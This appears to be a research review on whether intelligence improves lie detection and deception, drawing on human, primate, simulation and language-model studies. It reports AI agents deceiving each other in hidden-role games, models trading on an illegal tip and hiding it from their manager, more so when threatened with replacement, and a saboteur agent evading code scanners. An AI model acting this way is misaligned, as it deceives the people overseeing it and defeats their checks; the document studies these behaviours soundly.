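*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no training or lie-detecting equipment, and they usually faced equal numbers of truths and lies, so they would have been right half the time by guessing. They were right 54 per cent of the time, recognising 61 per cent of truths and only 47 per cent of lies.

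Those figures imply a d′ of about 0.2, compared with 1 for the used-car buyers in the model. Bond and DePaulo argue that people are not hopeless at the task. Judges differ so little in accuracy that their small advantage over guessing equals about 0.4 standard deviations, an ordinary effect size in social psychology. People also judged lies more accurately when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them.

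For premise 2, the similarity between judges matters more than their average accuracy. In a second meta-analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo corrected the results of 247 samples for chance variation. They estimated that judges' real ability to detect lies has a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people. If nearly everyone has the same ability, differences in intelligence can't have much effect on it, at least within the human range. Another meta-analysis, covering 108 studies and 16,537 people, found no significant relation between education and accuracy, and police officers and court judges did no better than students.

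People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs away. Hartwig and Bond compared these explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) and concluded that weak signs were the main problem. A smarter judge could correct mistaken beliefs about how liars behave, but intelligence helps little when liars give few signs.

The used-car model needs a small change, because it put all the noise in the buyer, and here much of it comes from the speakers, since some honest people fidget and some liars are calm. Suppose half the variance came from the judge, and he became clever enough to eliminate that half. His d′ would rise from 0.2 to 0.28, and his accuracy from 54 to 56 per cent.

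The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed truth-default theory partly to explain why accuracy in these experiments is only slightly better than chance. The theory holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Levine writes in *When to believe lies*, an essay for the online magazine IAI, that without such a trigger people don't even think about whether someone is being honest. He thinks this habit serves people well most of the time, because a few prolific liars tell most of the lies.

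A simple calculation supports him. Suppose 95 of every 100 statements a person hears are true. If she believes them all, she is right 95 times. If she sorts them as the laboratory judges did, recognising 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies, she is right roughly 60 times. But if she believes everything, she misses all five lies, and one of them may be about something important.

Outside the laboratory, people catch lies in other ways. In 2002 Levine and four colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had uncovered and explain how they had uncovered it. Most had relied on what other people told them, physical evidence, a conflict with something they already knew, or a confession, and few had relied on the liar's behaviour.

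Intelligence more plausibly helps people check a story against evidence. Someone who compares a seller's story with a bank statement has to remember the story, notice the contradiction and think of innocent explanations for it. Most laboratory experiments remove that work by showing judges only a stranger. The 54 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that intelligence helps little with reading faces and voices, but it shows almost nothing about whether intelligence helps people find and use evidence.

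Better questions can also produce better evidence. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which interviewers made lying more mentally demanding. Accuracy was 71 per cent in those interviews and 56 per cent in standard ones. An intelligent interviewer might well think of such questions unprompted, but researchers designed the methods behind these figures in advance.

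People may not use their ability to judge goodness. Shieber (2023) argues in *An Idle and Most False Imposition* that listeners pay more attention to speakers' social status than to their truthfulness. If Shieber is right, greater intelligence might mainly help listeners work out more quickly who has high status.

### Misinformation and fraud

A reader can compare a news headline with what he already knows, so intelligence should help more in judging headlines than in judging strangers' faces. *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation* (Sultan et al., 2024) pooled 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged headlines true or false. Participants were right about 68 per cent of the time. Those who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking, which use problems whose obvious answer is wrong, were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but those with more education were not. Analytical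 thinkers were also more inclined than others to accept headlines that suited their politics, so their advantage was smallest on those headlines.

Research on fraud is less consistent. *Correlates of Susceptibility to Scams in Older Adults Without Dementia* (James, Boyle and Bennett, 2014) found that among 639 older people, those with lower cognitive scores were more susceptible. The study measured susceptibility by asking about habits and attitudes, such as whether a person listens to telemarketers, and did not count losses. An *Investor Fraud Study* for the NASD Investor Education Foundation (2006) found that victims of investment fraud knew more about finance than people who had not been victims. Swindlers look for people with money to invest, who tend to know something about investing, so this finding doesn't show that financial knowledge makes people gullible. To isolate the effect of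 ability, a researcher would have to compare people who had received the same fraudulent offers.

### Language models as judges

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, differ far more in capability than people do, so an effect too small to see in people might be visible in them. Most studies have had the models judge statements made by people.

Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 automated classifiers, built over 25 years to detect lies from words alone, and found an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent. The 20-point difference between these classifiers and Bond and DePaulo's judges partly reflects training, because most of the classifiers had learned from examples labelled as true or false and the judges had no such examples. Large language models scored 1.2 percentage points lower than simple statistical methods such as logistic regression. Smaller language models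 of an earlier design scored 3.5 points higher than the simple methods, possibly because researchers had trained them for the task but had only given the larger models instructions.

These results count against a strong effect of capability, but they have serious weaknesses. Only 12 of the pooled reports used large language models, and the literature search ended in March 2025, so the newest systems are missing. Only 12 per cent of all the reports Loconte and colleagues reviewed used verifiable statements. In the most popular dataset, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the source.

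In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and students' denials of cheating, to four somewhat newer models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly the human average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate and also judged the most statements true. GPT-4o's accuracy did not differ significantly from Llama 3's, although GPT-4o is stronger on most general tests.

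Markowitz and Levine also had the models apply one of seven theories of deception, sometimes with relevant passages from the academic literature. The passages did not improve accuracy. Accuracy ranged only from 51 to 59 per cent across the theories, but the share of statements that the models classed as true ranged from 32 to 88 per cent. In terms of the used-car model, the choice of theory changed the cut-off but barely changed d′.

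More reasoning seems to have a similar effect. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), Barkett, Long and Thakur collected 4,800 judgements from eight models. The models built to reason at length before answering judged statements true less often than the other models did, but still more often than people do. Several advanced models also showed signs of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Miah and colleagues report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) that every model they tested was less accurate on courtroom testimony when it wrote out its reasoning.

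One reason may be that the models judge whether a statement is accurate, which is easier than judging whether the speaker is honest. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that language models tend to treat factual accuracy as a sign of honesty. That would help them detect false claims about public facts, but not the insincerity of a man who praises a film he hated, because everything he says about the film could be true.

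Even claims about public facts can be hard to judge. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which Matthew DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims already rated by the fact-checker PolitiFact. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, which is harder than answering "true" or "false". They did poorly even when they could reason at length and search the web, but did better when given selected evidence. This fits Levine's account of how people catch lies, since reliable evidence helped where extra reasoning did not.

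When the liar is an AI model, a judge may have access to evidence that human liars never provide. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, told 31 models to lie about trivia questions they could answer correctly, then tried to catch them with four detectors. One read the model's written reasoning, two examined its internal activity, and one used the probabilities it assigned to its answers. All four worked better on more capable models. However, only the liar's capability varied, so the result does not test premise 2.

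Cooney and colleagues then trained models to conceal things, such as a belief about the user's sex. The accuracy of the three detectors that did not read the written reasoning fell from 81–85 per cent to 50–65 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. The detector that did read it scored 82 per cent, partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Together, these studies provide little evidence that a more capable model is a much better judge of honesty. They are less informative about a model that can question a witness, request documents and check them, and premise 2 is most likely to be true of such a model.

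### Seeing what is good and wanting it

It is much harder to test whether smarter agents recognise what is morally good, because researchers have no agreed answers to mark them against. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* gives an example of how even well-meaning people might get it wrong. The blogger observes that children have lost much of their freedom to wander, and compares them to zoo animals whose keepers put safety ahead of happiness. Most parents want what is good for their children, but if the blogger is right, they have misjudged what that is.

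The main objection to premise 2 is that people can see what is good without wanting it enough. For example, the blogger describes people who know the ethical objections to factory-farmed chicken but still buy it, mostly because of its price. They would learn little about the ethics by becoming more intelligent. If people commonly behave this way, they could become much better at recognising goodness without making their society any better.

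However, the cancelling argument doesn't need people to want goodness for its own sake. A pharmacist who buys store-brand aspirin only wants to cure a headache cheaply, but her choice still rewards the company that offers the better deal. A selfish merchant likewise prefers an honest partner because he would bear the loss if he were cheated. When many people choose well for themselves, good suppliers and partners prosper even if no one intends it.

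Bronnenberg and colleagues estimated the size of this reward by supposing that every shopper chose headache remedies as a pharmacist or physician does and that prices stayed the same. The national brands would lose half their variable profits, equal to 19 per cent of all spending on these products. Store brands would gain 5 per cent of that spending and shoppers 4 per cent. The gains are smaller than the loss, so better judgement would at first mainly reduce expensive brands' profits. Shoppers would gain more once prices adjusted. The estimates leave out any later change in what companies advertise and sell, which matters most to premise 1.

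The reply works only to the extent that the person choosing bears the consequences of the choice. A voter bears a tiny share of the consequences of her own vote, so she has little selfish reason to study the candidates, however good she would be at it. When a shopper buys chicken, the consequences fall mostly on the bird. If she became a better judge of chicken for her own purposes, she would find the tastiest meat at the lowest price. If crowding the birds makes the meat cheaper without spoiling the taste, her better judgement rewards the farmer who crowds them.

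## Whether smarter agents deceive better, and more often

Premise 3 is about the ability to deceive, but the cancelling argument also depends on willingness, meaning how readily an agent deceives when it has the chance. Suppose 30 of the town's 50 owners of failing cars try to deceive buyers, and 15 of them succeed. If everyone becomes smarter and the success rate rises from 50 to 70 per cent, 21 owners succeed as long as 30 still try. If only 20 still try, 14 succeed, which is fewer than before.

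The exponent *b* in the model describes only the ability to deceive. Most of the evidence measures that ability, the willingness to deceive, or a mixture of the two. A count of observed lies reflects both, while a game whose rules require some players to lie mainly measures ability.

### Deception among primates

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that primates evolved large brains mainly to deal with one another. A monkey in a group has to keep track of who supports whom, win allies and outwit rivals. Its rivals do the same, so each gain in cunning makes further cunning more useful. If this is right, intelligence evolved partly for deceiving others.

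Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp's *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004) tested whether primates deceive more often if their species has a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is especially large in monkeys and apes. They used field researchers' reports of tactical deception, in which an animal uses normal behaviour in a setting where others will misread it. In a well-known case, a young baboon saw an adult dig up food and screamed as if under attack. Its mother chased the adult away, and the youngster ate the food. Across 18 species, those with a larger neocortex had more reported deception, after Byrne and Corp allowed for how much researchers had studied each species. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

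These reports describe deception that animals actually carried out, which is the kind of evidence the cancelling argument requires. But a researcher who expects chimpanzees to be cunning may see a trick where someone watching a lemur would see an accident. The reports also can't show whether large-brained species try to deceive more often or just have more ways of doing it, and they contain little evidence about detection, which a larger neocortex presumably improves too.

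In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (2013), Luke McNally and Andrew Jackson offer a different explanation of why deception varies. In their model, some animals cooperate only with partners who seem to cooperate in return. These animals refuse to help open cheats but still help those who hide their cheating. Deceivers therefore benefit most where others cooperate conditionally. McNally and Jackson found support for this in a comparison of primate species.

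If they are right, frequent deception may be partly a sign that a society has a lot of cooperation to exploit. If nobody in a town trusts service records, nobody has a reason to forge them, but the town is hardly better off. Counting lies is therefore a poor way to judge which of two societies is better, unless we also account for how much honest dealing each has.

### Bluffing adults and lying children

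In *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence* (2021), Martin Turpin and colleagues separately measured people's ability and willingness to bluff, in two studies with 1,017 participants in total. To measure willingness, they asked participants how well they knew a list of concepts, some of which did not exist. To measure ability, they asked participants to make up convincing explanations of concepts they knew nothing about, and had other people rate the explanations. Those who wrote more convincing explanations scored higher on cognitive tests but were no more willing to bluff.

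The first result supports premise 3, but the raters couldn't question the writer and had nothing to lose by believing him. A good vocabulary helps a lot in such a task, but would help a used-car seller less if the buyer brought a mechanic. The second result matters more for the cancelling argument. If clever people bluff better but no more often, successful bluffing still rises with intelligence, but only because more of their bluffs succeed. However, people gain almost nothing by claiming to know an invented concept in a questionnaire, and intelligence might affect willingness to bluff differently where bluffing earns money.

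In young children, ability and willingness are harder to separate. To deceive someone on purpose, a child has to understand that another person can believe something false. Psychologists call this understanding theory of mind, and it develops quickly between three and five. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee studied it in *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children's Lying Behavior* (2008) by leaving children alone with a hidden toy and asking them not to peek. Many peeked and denied it. Some then gave themselves away by naming the toy when asked to guess what it was. Children who better understood false beliefs were more likely to deny peeking, and those who could also reason about what one person thinks another believes were better at keeping up the lie.

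Such a correlation could simply reflect general maturity. To address this, Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues took three-year-olds who had been unable to lie in a game and taught some about mental states and others about physical objects (*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, 2015). The children taught about mental states began to deceive consistently and still did so more than a month later, while those taught about physical objects lied significantly less.

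These findings are compatible with Turpin's. A three-year-old who cannot imagine a false belief cannot try to create one, so the first gains in ability also increase lying. Nearly all adults can lie, and whether they do probably depends more on what they stand to gain, whether they expect to get away with it and whether they would feel bad about it. The experiment with three-year-olds is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if adults became cleverer.

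### Language models in games of hidden roles

Much of the evidence on AI agents comes from social deduction games, in which a few players with hidden roles must mislead the others, who try to identify them. In Mafia, for example, the mafia secretly kill a player each night, and each day everyone argues and votes to remove a suspect. Because the rules require some players to lie, these games give more direct evidence of how well an agent deceives than of whether it would choose to.

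Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 games of Mafia played by copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with 28 games played by people recruited online. GPT-4-Turbo, another model, read each transcript without being told the players' roles and named two suspects. At least one suspect was a mafia member in 52 per cent of the model games and 59 per cent of the human games. Random guesses would have achieved this in 38 and 40 per cent, respectively. Both suspects were mafia members in 8 per cent of the model games and 13 per cent of the human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people.

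The evidence for that is weak. About 2.5 of the 6 points between 52 and 59 per cent arise because the human games had slightly fewer players on average, which makes guessing easier. The standard error of the gap would be about 7 points, larger than the gap, even if every transcript were independent, and they are not, because each game supplied one transcript per day of play. On the fourth day the order reversed, though only 17 games lasted that long.

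The two sets of games also differ in ways unrelated to skill at lying. The models produced roughly 29,500 words a game and the people about 430. Kao and colleagues doubt that the length confused the detector, because its accuracy generally rose as it read more days of play. A liar's success also depends on how honest players sound. In the used-car model, d′ can shrink because the innocent look guilty. Every player in the model games was a copy of GPT-4o, and the innocent ones may have sounded as calculating as the mafia. Because no other model played, the experiment can't show whether a more capable one would lie better.

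To study how models deceive, Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which impostors on a spaceship try to kill crewmates without being found out. Every player was a copy of Meta's Llama 3.2. Another model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive remarks into types, and its labels matched those of human coders on 86 per cent of a sample of 50. Vague or evasive remarks made up 91.2 per cent of the deceptive remarks, and outright falsehoods made up 2.2 per cent. In a typical evasion, a player admitted having been near the scene but claimed not to have seen much.

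No type of deception predicted who won. The numbers of impostors and of players voted out mattered far more. Evasive remarks were more common in games with more votes to remove players, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. This may be partly because games with more votes have more meetings, and so more chances to say something evasive.

It is unclear whether the models tell few lies because they are unable or unwilling to tell more. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training penalises open lies but not evasion, which would make the models unwilling. A weak model might also be vague because it can't construct an alibi that fits the other players' accounts. Running the same games with models of different strengths, trained in the same way, would help separate these explanations. The study shows that agents can use a lot of deceptive language and gain nothing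 from it, so counting such language can overstate the harm.

A less formal contest did include models of different strengths. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a saboteur hunt in the AI Village, a project in which AI agents have their own computers and share a group chat. Twelve agents built a computer game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 had to slip a reference to eggs into the game without being noticed. The others could call meetings and vote out a suspect for the day.

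Only two saboteurs succeeded, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both on their second attempt. The agents had written programs that searched new code for egg-related words, and Opus 4.6 got past them by drawing an egg shape instead. The failures had several causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed for lack of ability, announcing its plan in the group chat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first refused, calling the decision ethical but also noting that it might be voted out of building the game. Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day, apparently following its example. Both later accepted the role without hesitation, and the others caught Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.1 planned to write the egg scanner itself so that it could evade it, but did not go through with it.

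The more capable models generally made fewer slips and covered their tracks better, which fits premise 3. But Sonnet 4.5 succeeded where the newer Sonnet 4.6 did not, and two of the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2, never rolled a 1. With so few attempts, the hunt is more useful as a set of examples than as a ranking. It also shows that willingness can change quickly. Sonnet 4.5 first refused and later won in the same contest, presumably without becoming much more intelligent in between, though it did learn from earlier attempts.

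### Instructions, pressure and mixed motives

When researchers leave an agent free to choose, its instructions can matter much more than its size. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, had seven openly available models manage an investment portfolio. Public advice was to hold a certain share, but a private tip, which was illegal to trade on, revealed a coming merger. The researchers recorded whether the model traded on the tip, hid the reason in its report, and still hid it when its manager asked directly. Working alone, the models did all three in 31 per cent of runs.

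The figure was 7 per cent when the instructions told the models to act lawfully and avoid deception, and 60 per cent when they told the same models to pursue profit even if that required deception. The models' general ability had not changed. The next table shows how much difference size made within each family, averaged over all the instructions. Size is in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

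| Model, working alone | Size | Traded on the tip | Hid the reason, if it traded | Traded, hid the reason and kept denying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 32.2% | 73.4% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 40.0% | 97.1% | 37.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 48.3% | 93.1% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 59.7% | 99.7% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 8 | 25.9% | 89.6% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 70 | 14.7% | 77.8% | 10.4% |

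The larger model deceived more in two families and less in the third. The change with size ranged from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 16, compared with a gap of 53 points between the strictest and the most permissive instructions. Llama 3.3, which is the same size as the larger Llama 3.1 but newer, did all three in only 23.5 per cent of runs. Size is an imperfect measure of capability, but these results give little reason to expect willingness to deceive to rise steadily with capability. They also don't show how convincing the lies were, because the manager was scripted and nobody tested whether he would have believed them.

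Training can also make a model less willing to deceive while leaving it about as capable. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on examples of honesty unrelated to trading, then adjusted them further to match the word choices of a smaller model with similar training. The share of runs with sustained deception fell from 31 to 6 per cent, while scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 3.2 points.

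How the work is organised also affects how willing agents are to deceive. When three copies of a model split the job into gathering information, planning and deciding, sustained deception doubled to 62 per cent. The difference was largest when the scenario threatened the firm with closure and the agent with replacement. Under that threat, and with instructions to behave ethically, a model working alone sustained a deception in 9 per cent of runs and a team in 80 per cent. The team members were copies of the model that worked alone, so greater individual intelligence can't explain the difference.

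An agent can mislead others without being hostile to them. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), two simulated drones explored a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 2 points. Both were to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Only the first drone could see the map, and it had to tell the second what the available squares were worth. The second drone then chose a square, and the first chose from those left. Of the 128 values the first drone reported, 72 were false, and all eight runs contained false reports.

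In one round, the two best squares were worth 2 points and 1 point, so the team would score 3 whichever drone took which. If the first drone had told the truth, its partner would presumably have taken the 2. Instead it reported the better square as worth 0 and the other as worth 2, then took the better square itself. The lie gained it a point without changing the team's score. A selfish motive that only broke ties was enough to produce frequent deception, at least where the victim couldn't check. If the second drone had needed accurate values for later decisions, the same habit could have hurt the team.

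### When deceiving others pays

Simulations of evolution, in which agents copy strategies that earn more than their own, show how willingness to deceive might spread through a society. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which each agent can pay into a common pot, which is then tripled and shared out. Defectors openly pay nothing. Deceivers also pay nothing but pretend to have paid, so they escape the agents who punish defectors.

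Pretending has a cost, which depends partly on skill. Without investigators, it is

cost of deceiving = (number of agents to convince) × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill)

Here trust is the share of the population that appears to cooperate, and skill runs from 0 to 1. Raising skill from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the cost of deceiving, which is premise 3 in numerical form. Trust matters just as much, and the cost is close to zero when nearly everyone appears to cooperate. Before Sarkadi and colleagues introduced deceivers, almost the whole population cooperated and punished defectors. Afterwards, with nobody to investigate them, deceivers averaged 30 per cent of the population and open defectors 32 per cent, while only 19 per cent cooperated.

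Those agents copied whatever earned them most, with no interest in beating anyone. In the model from *The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024), as summarised in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026), deception is evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others, and not when they care solely about their own payoffs. Deception is stable if no other strategy can spread once everyone deceives. It can be common without being stable, so the two results need not conflict. In the common-pot game, a population made up entirely of deceivers would have an empty pot, and an agent who stayed out of the game for a small fixed income would do better. Agents who care about their relative position have less reason to abandon deception, because a loss that falls on everyone equally puts nobody behind.

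Song and colleagues study a version of the game in which agents do care about relative position, and one agent's gain in each meeting is the other's loss. Truth-tellers are honest and trusting, while investigators are honest but check what others say. Suppose exploiting a truth-teller is worth 0.5, investigating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.25, deceiving lowers it by θ (theta), and exposure carries no extra penalty. A deceiver then gains 0.5 − θ from a truth-teller and 0.25 − θ from an investigator. A truth-teller gains 0.25 from an investigator by not checking.

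If θ is 0.1, deceivers beat both other types. If θ is 0.6, truth-tellers beat both. At 0.4 the game works like rock-paper-scissors, with deceivers beating truth-tellers, investigators beating deceivers, and truth-tellers beating investigators. The population then goes round in circles. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, a little algebra gives the mix at the centre of the cycle:

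- deceivers: 0.25 / 0.5, or 50 per cent
- truth-tellers: (θ − 0.25) / 0.5
- investigators: (0.5 − θ) / 0.5

The share of deceivers doesn't depend on the cost of deceiving, θ, as long as θ stays above the cost of investigating. If skill lowers θ from 0.4 to 0.3, half the population still deceives, but truth-tellers fall from 30 to 10 per cent and investigators rise from 20 to 40. If θ drops below the cost of investigating, deceivers take over. Lowering the cost of investigating does reduce their share. If θ halves from 0.4 to 0.2 and the cost of investigating halves from 0.25 to 0.125, deceivers fall to 25 per cent. The exact figures depend on these simple payoffs, but they show that the share of deceivers need not rise when agents get better at deceiving.

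Agents also deceived more when Song and colleagues added trusting agents, who always told the truth and never checked on others. On a grid where each agent dealt with four neighbours, 85 per cent of the remaining agents were deceivers when these fixed truth-tellers made up 13 per cent of the population. Adding fixed investigators instead encouraged truth-telling. The effect of the truth-tellers resembles McNally and Jackson's account of primates, in which cooperation gives deceivers something to exploit.

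Competition for an audience can make AI models deceive more often, even when nobody intends it. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models on the messages that worked best with simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to stay truthful. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. These are relative increases, so a large one may start from a small base. Real audiences might also have punished some of the false claims that the simulated ones rewarded.

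El and Zou rewarded success with the audience, never deception itself. Some false claims succeeded, so training made them more common. A more capable model might discover such claims sooner, which would make it more willing to deceive wherever deception wins customers. It might also discover honest messages that sell just as well. Which it would find more often depends on how easily the audience can tell true claims from false ones.

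## Which ability grows faster, and what happens when only some agents are smarter

False claims benefit the deceiver less when the audience can recognise them, so the spread of deception depends on whether judges improve as fast as deceivers. Premise 4 is that judges do improve as fast. To test it, a researcher must measure both abilities in the same subjects, preferably in the same task, because a ten-point gain on a quiz about headlines can't be compared with a ten-point gain in bluffing. Few studies meet that condition, and most that do are games between language models. One game also matches strong models against weak ones, so we can compare the effect of a capability gap with the effect of improving both sides together.

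### Whether good liars catch liars

*Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) reviews an experiment that the same researchers first published in 2012 as *You can't kid a kidder*. They seated 51 adults, all strangers to each other, in circles of five or six. Each person first filled in a survey of opinions, such as whether to ban smoking in all public places. In every round, one player turned over a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth. The player then spent about 20 seconds arguing for their real opinion or the opposite one, and the others marked the speaker as truthful or lying. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

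This design suits premise 4 because Wright and colleagues scored both judges and speakers in d′. A speaker's d′ measures how well the others distinguished his lies from his truths, so a good liar has a low d′. The averages were 0.24 for judges and 0.27 for speakers, close to the 0.2 that follows from Bond and DePaulo's much larger collection. The two scores had a correlation of −0.35, meaning that people who were better at catching lies also tended to tell lies that were harder to catch.

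Lying and catching liars therefore seem to draw partly on the same skill, as premise 4 assumes. The overlap looks small, since a correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation, but scores based on 10 or 20 short speeches are noisy and probably understate it. A bigger problem for the cancelling argument is that the shared skill did not look like intelligence. IQ had no significant correlation with either score, and none of the correlations reached 0.19. However, only 31 of the 51 people took the IQ test, and in a group that small a correlation below about 0.35 would not have been significant, so a modest effect of intelligence could easily have gone unnoticed.

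The shared skill may involve knowing that hesitation looks suspicious, since someone who knows this can listen for it in others and avoid it himself. People took 6.5 seconds on average to begin a lie and 4.6 seconds to begin a true statement, and the better liars tended to show a smaller difference. Wright and colleagues tentatively suggest that people learn such things through practice in everyday life. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* reports the same link between the two skills in a second experiment with this task. Two earlier studies had not found it, possibly because their liars and judges never interacted.

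If the skill comes from practice and depends little on general intelligence, making everyone smarter would barely change how well people lie or judge lies. The two effects would be equal, as premise 4 requires, but only because both were close to zero, so premises 2 and 3 would be false for this kind of lie. The result is also weak evidence about lies that people can check, because nobody in the circle could look up what a stranger really thought about smoking.

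More generally, such correlations can't show which ability grows faster. Children with long arms tend to have long legs, but that doesn't tell us whether arms or legs grow faster. To compare growth, a researcher needs subjects at clearly different levels of ability, which is the main reason to study language models.

### Language models on both sides

An early example is the murder game in *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023). Players locked in a house search for a key while one of them, the killer, tries to murder the rest. After each murder, every survivor makes a statement, and then they vote on whom to banish. O'Gara used four OpenAI models, now obsolete. From weakest to strongest on standard tests, they were GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model played the killer against innocent players running on each of the four, for 50 or 100 games per pairing.

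Discussion lets the killer lie, but it also lets innocent players share what they know, and in this game sharing mattered more. When Curie played every role, the players banished the killer in 33 per cent of games without discussion and 55 per cent with it. For GPT-3.5 the rise was smaller, from 32 to 43 per cent. Players who had not seen the murder gained most. Curie players who had seen it voted for the killer 82 per cent of the time without discussion but 70 per cent with it, so the killer evidently persuaded some of them to disregard what they had seen. GPT-3.5 eyewitnesses voted for the killer every time, with or without discussion.

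In O'Gara's best-known result, the stronger of two killers did better in 18 of 24 comparisons with the same innocent players. Stronger killers were hardly more careful, as 20 per cent of their murders had an eyewitness, compared with 21 per cent for weaker ones. Their advantage came mainly from the votes of players who had seen nothing and had to rely on the discussion. This is good evidence for premise 3, at least among these four models.

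Premise 4 also needs the opposite comparison, in which the killer stays the same and the innocent players change. O'Gara doesn't make this comparison, but his table of results contains the figures. Stronger innocent players banished the killer more often in 20 of the 24 cases. The two effects were also about the same size. On average, replacing a weaker killer with a stronger one lowered the banishment rate from 51 to about 36 per cent, and replacing weaker innocent players with stronger ones raised it from about 36 to 51. Later papers cite *Hoodwinked* as evidence that detection lags behind deception, but its overall results are closer to even. The main exception is GPT-4 playing against itself, where the innocent players banished the killer in only 26 per cent of games. The rate was 43 per cent when GPT-3.5 played itself and 56 per cent when Curie did, but only 32 per cent for Ada, the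 weakest model, so there is no steady trend.

The case for deception growing faster begins with *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), in which ten agents play a game. Three are traitors who know each other, and seven are faithful agents who don't know who the traitors are. Each night the traitors remove one faithful agent, and each day everyone votes to remove a suspect. All ten agents in a game ran on the same model (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o), with ten games per model. This is the right comparison for premise 4 because changing the model changes deceivers and judges together.

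| Model playing every role | Faithful agents' votes that named a traitor | Traitors who survived |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 93% |

Curvo suggests that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception. The figure for GPT-4o is far worse than guessing. At the first vote, three of the eight agents a faithful agent could name were traitors, so random votes would have been right 37.5 per cent of the time. In the used-car model, the best disguise only makes failing cars look as good as sound ones, but here the traitors apparently looked better than the faithful agents. Traitors running on the other two models voted together just as reliably, so the GPT-4o result does not seem to come simply from traitors voting as a bloc and others following them.

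The experiment is too small to provide strong evidence. If the faithful agents never remove a traitor, a game ends after two votes, so GPT-4o's 10 per cent is based on roughly twenty rounds of voting. The three models also can't be clearly ranked by ability. DeepSeek-V3 performs about as well as GPT-4o on many general tests, yet its results were almost identical to those of the weaker GPT-4o mini. Curvo describes the runs as a demonstration of the game and the findings as preliminary.

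Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, provide stronger evidence for the same conclusion. They ran 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors drawn at random from 18 models popular in April 2025. The models received only the rules, with no examples of how to deceive. Each model earned two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate. On this scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

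Models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks), were rated much higher as impostors than the other models. As crewmates, they did about as well as smaller models without that training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also ran 400 games with only two models, in which Llama 3.3 was the better impostor and the much smaller Phi-4 was the better crewmate.

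If these ratings measure what they seem to, newer models had become better deceivers without becoming better judges, and premise 4 was false for models of that period. The main doubt is that an impostor is one of two on his side while a crewmate is one of five. A single good judge therefore has less influence on the result, and the detection ratings would be close together even if some models were better judges. This could explain some of the difference between the two ratings. It doesn't explain why Phi-4 did better than Llama 3.3 as a crewmate, but that compares only two models.

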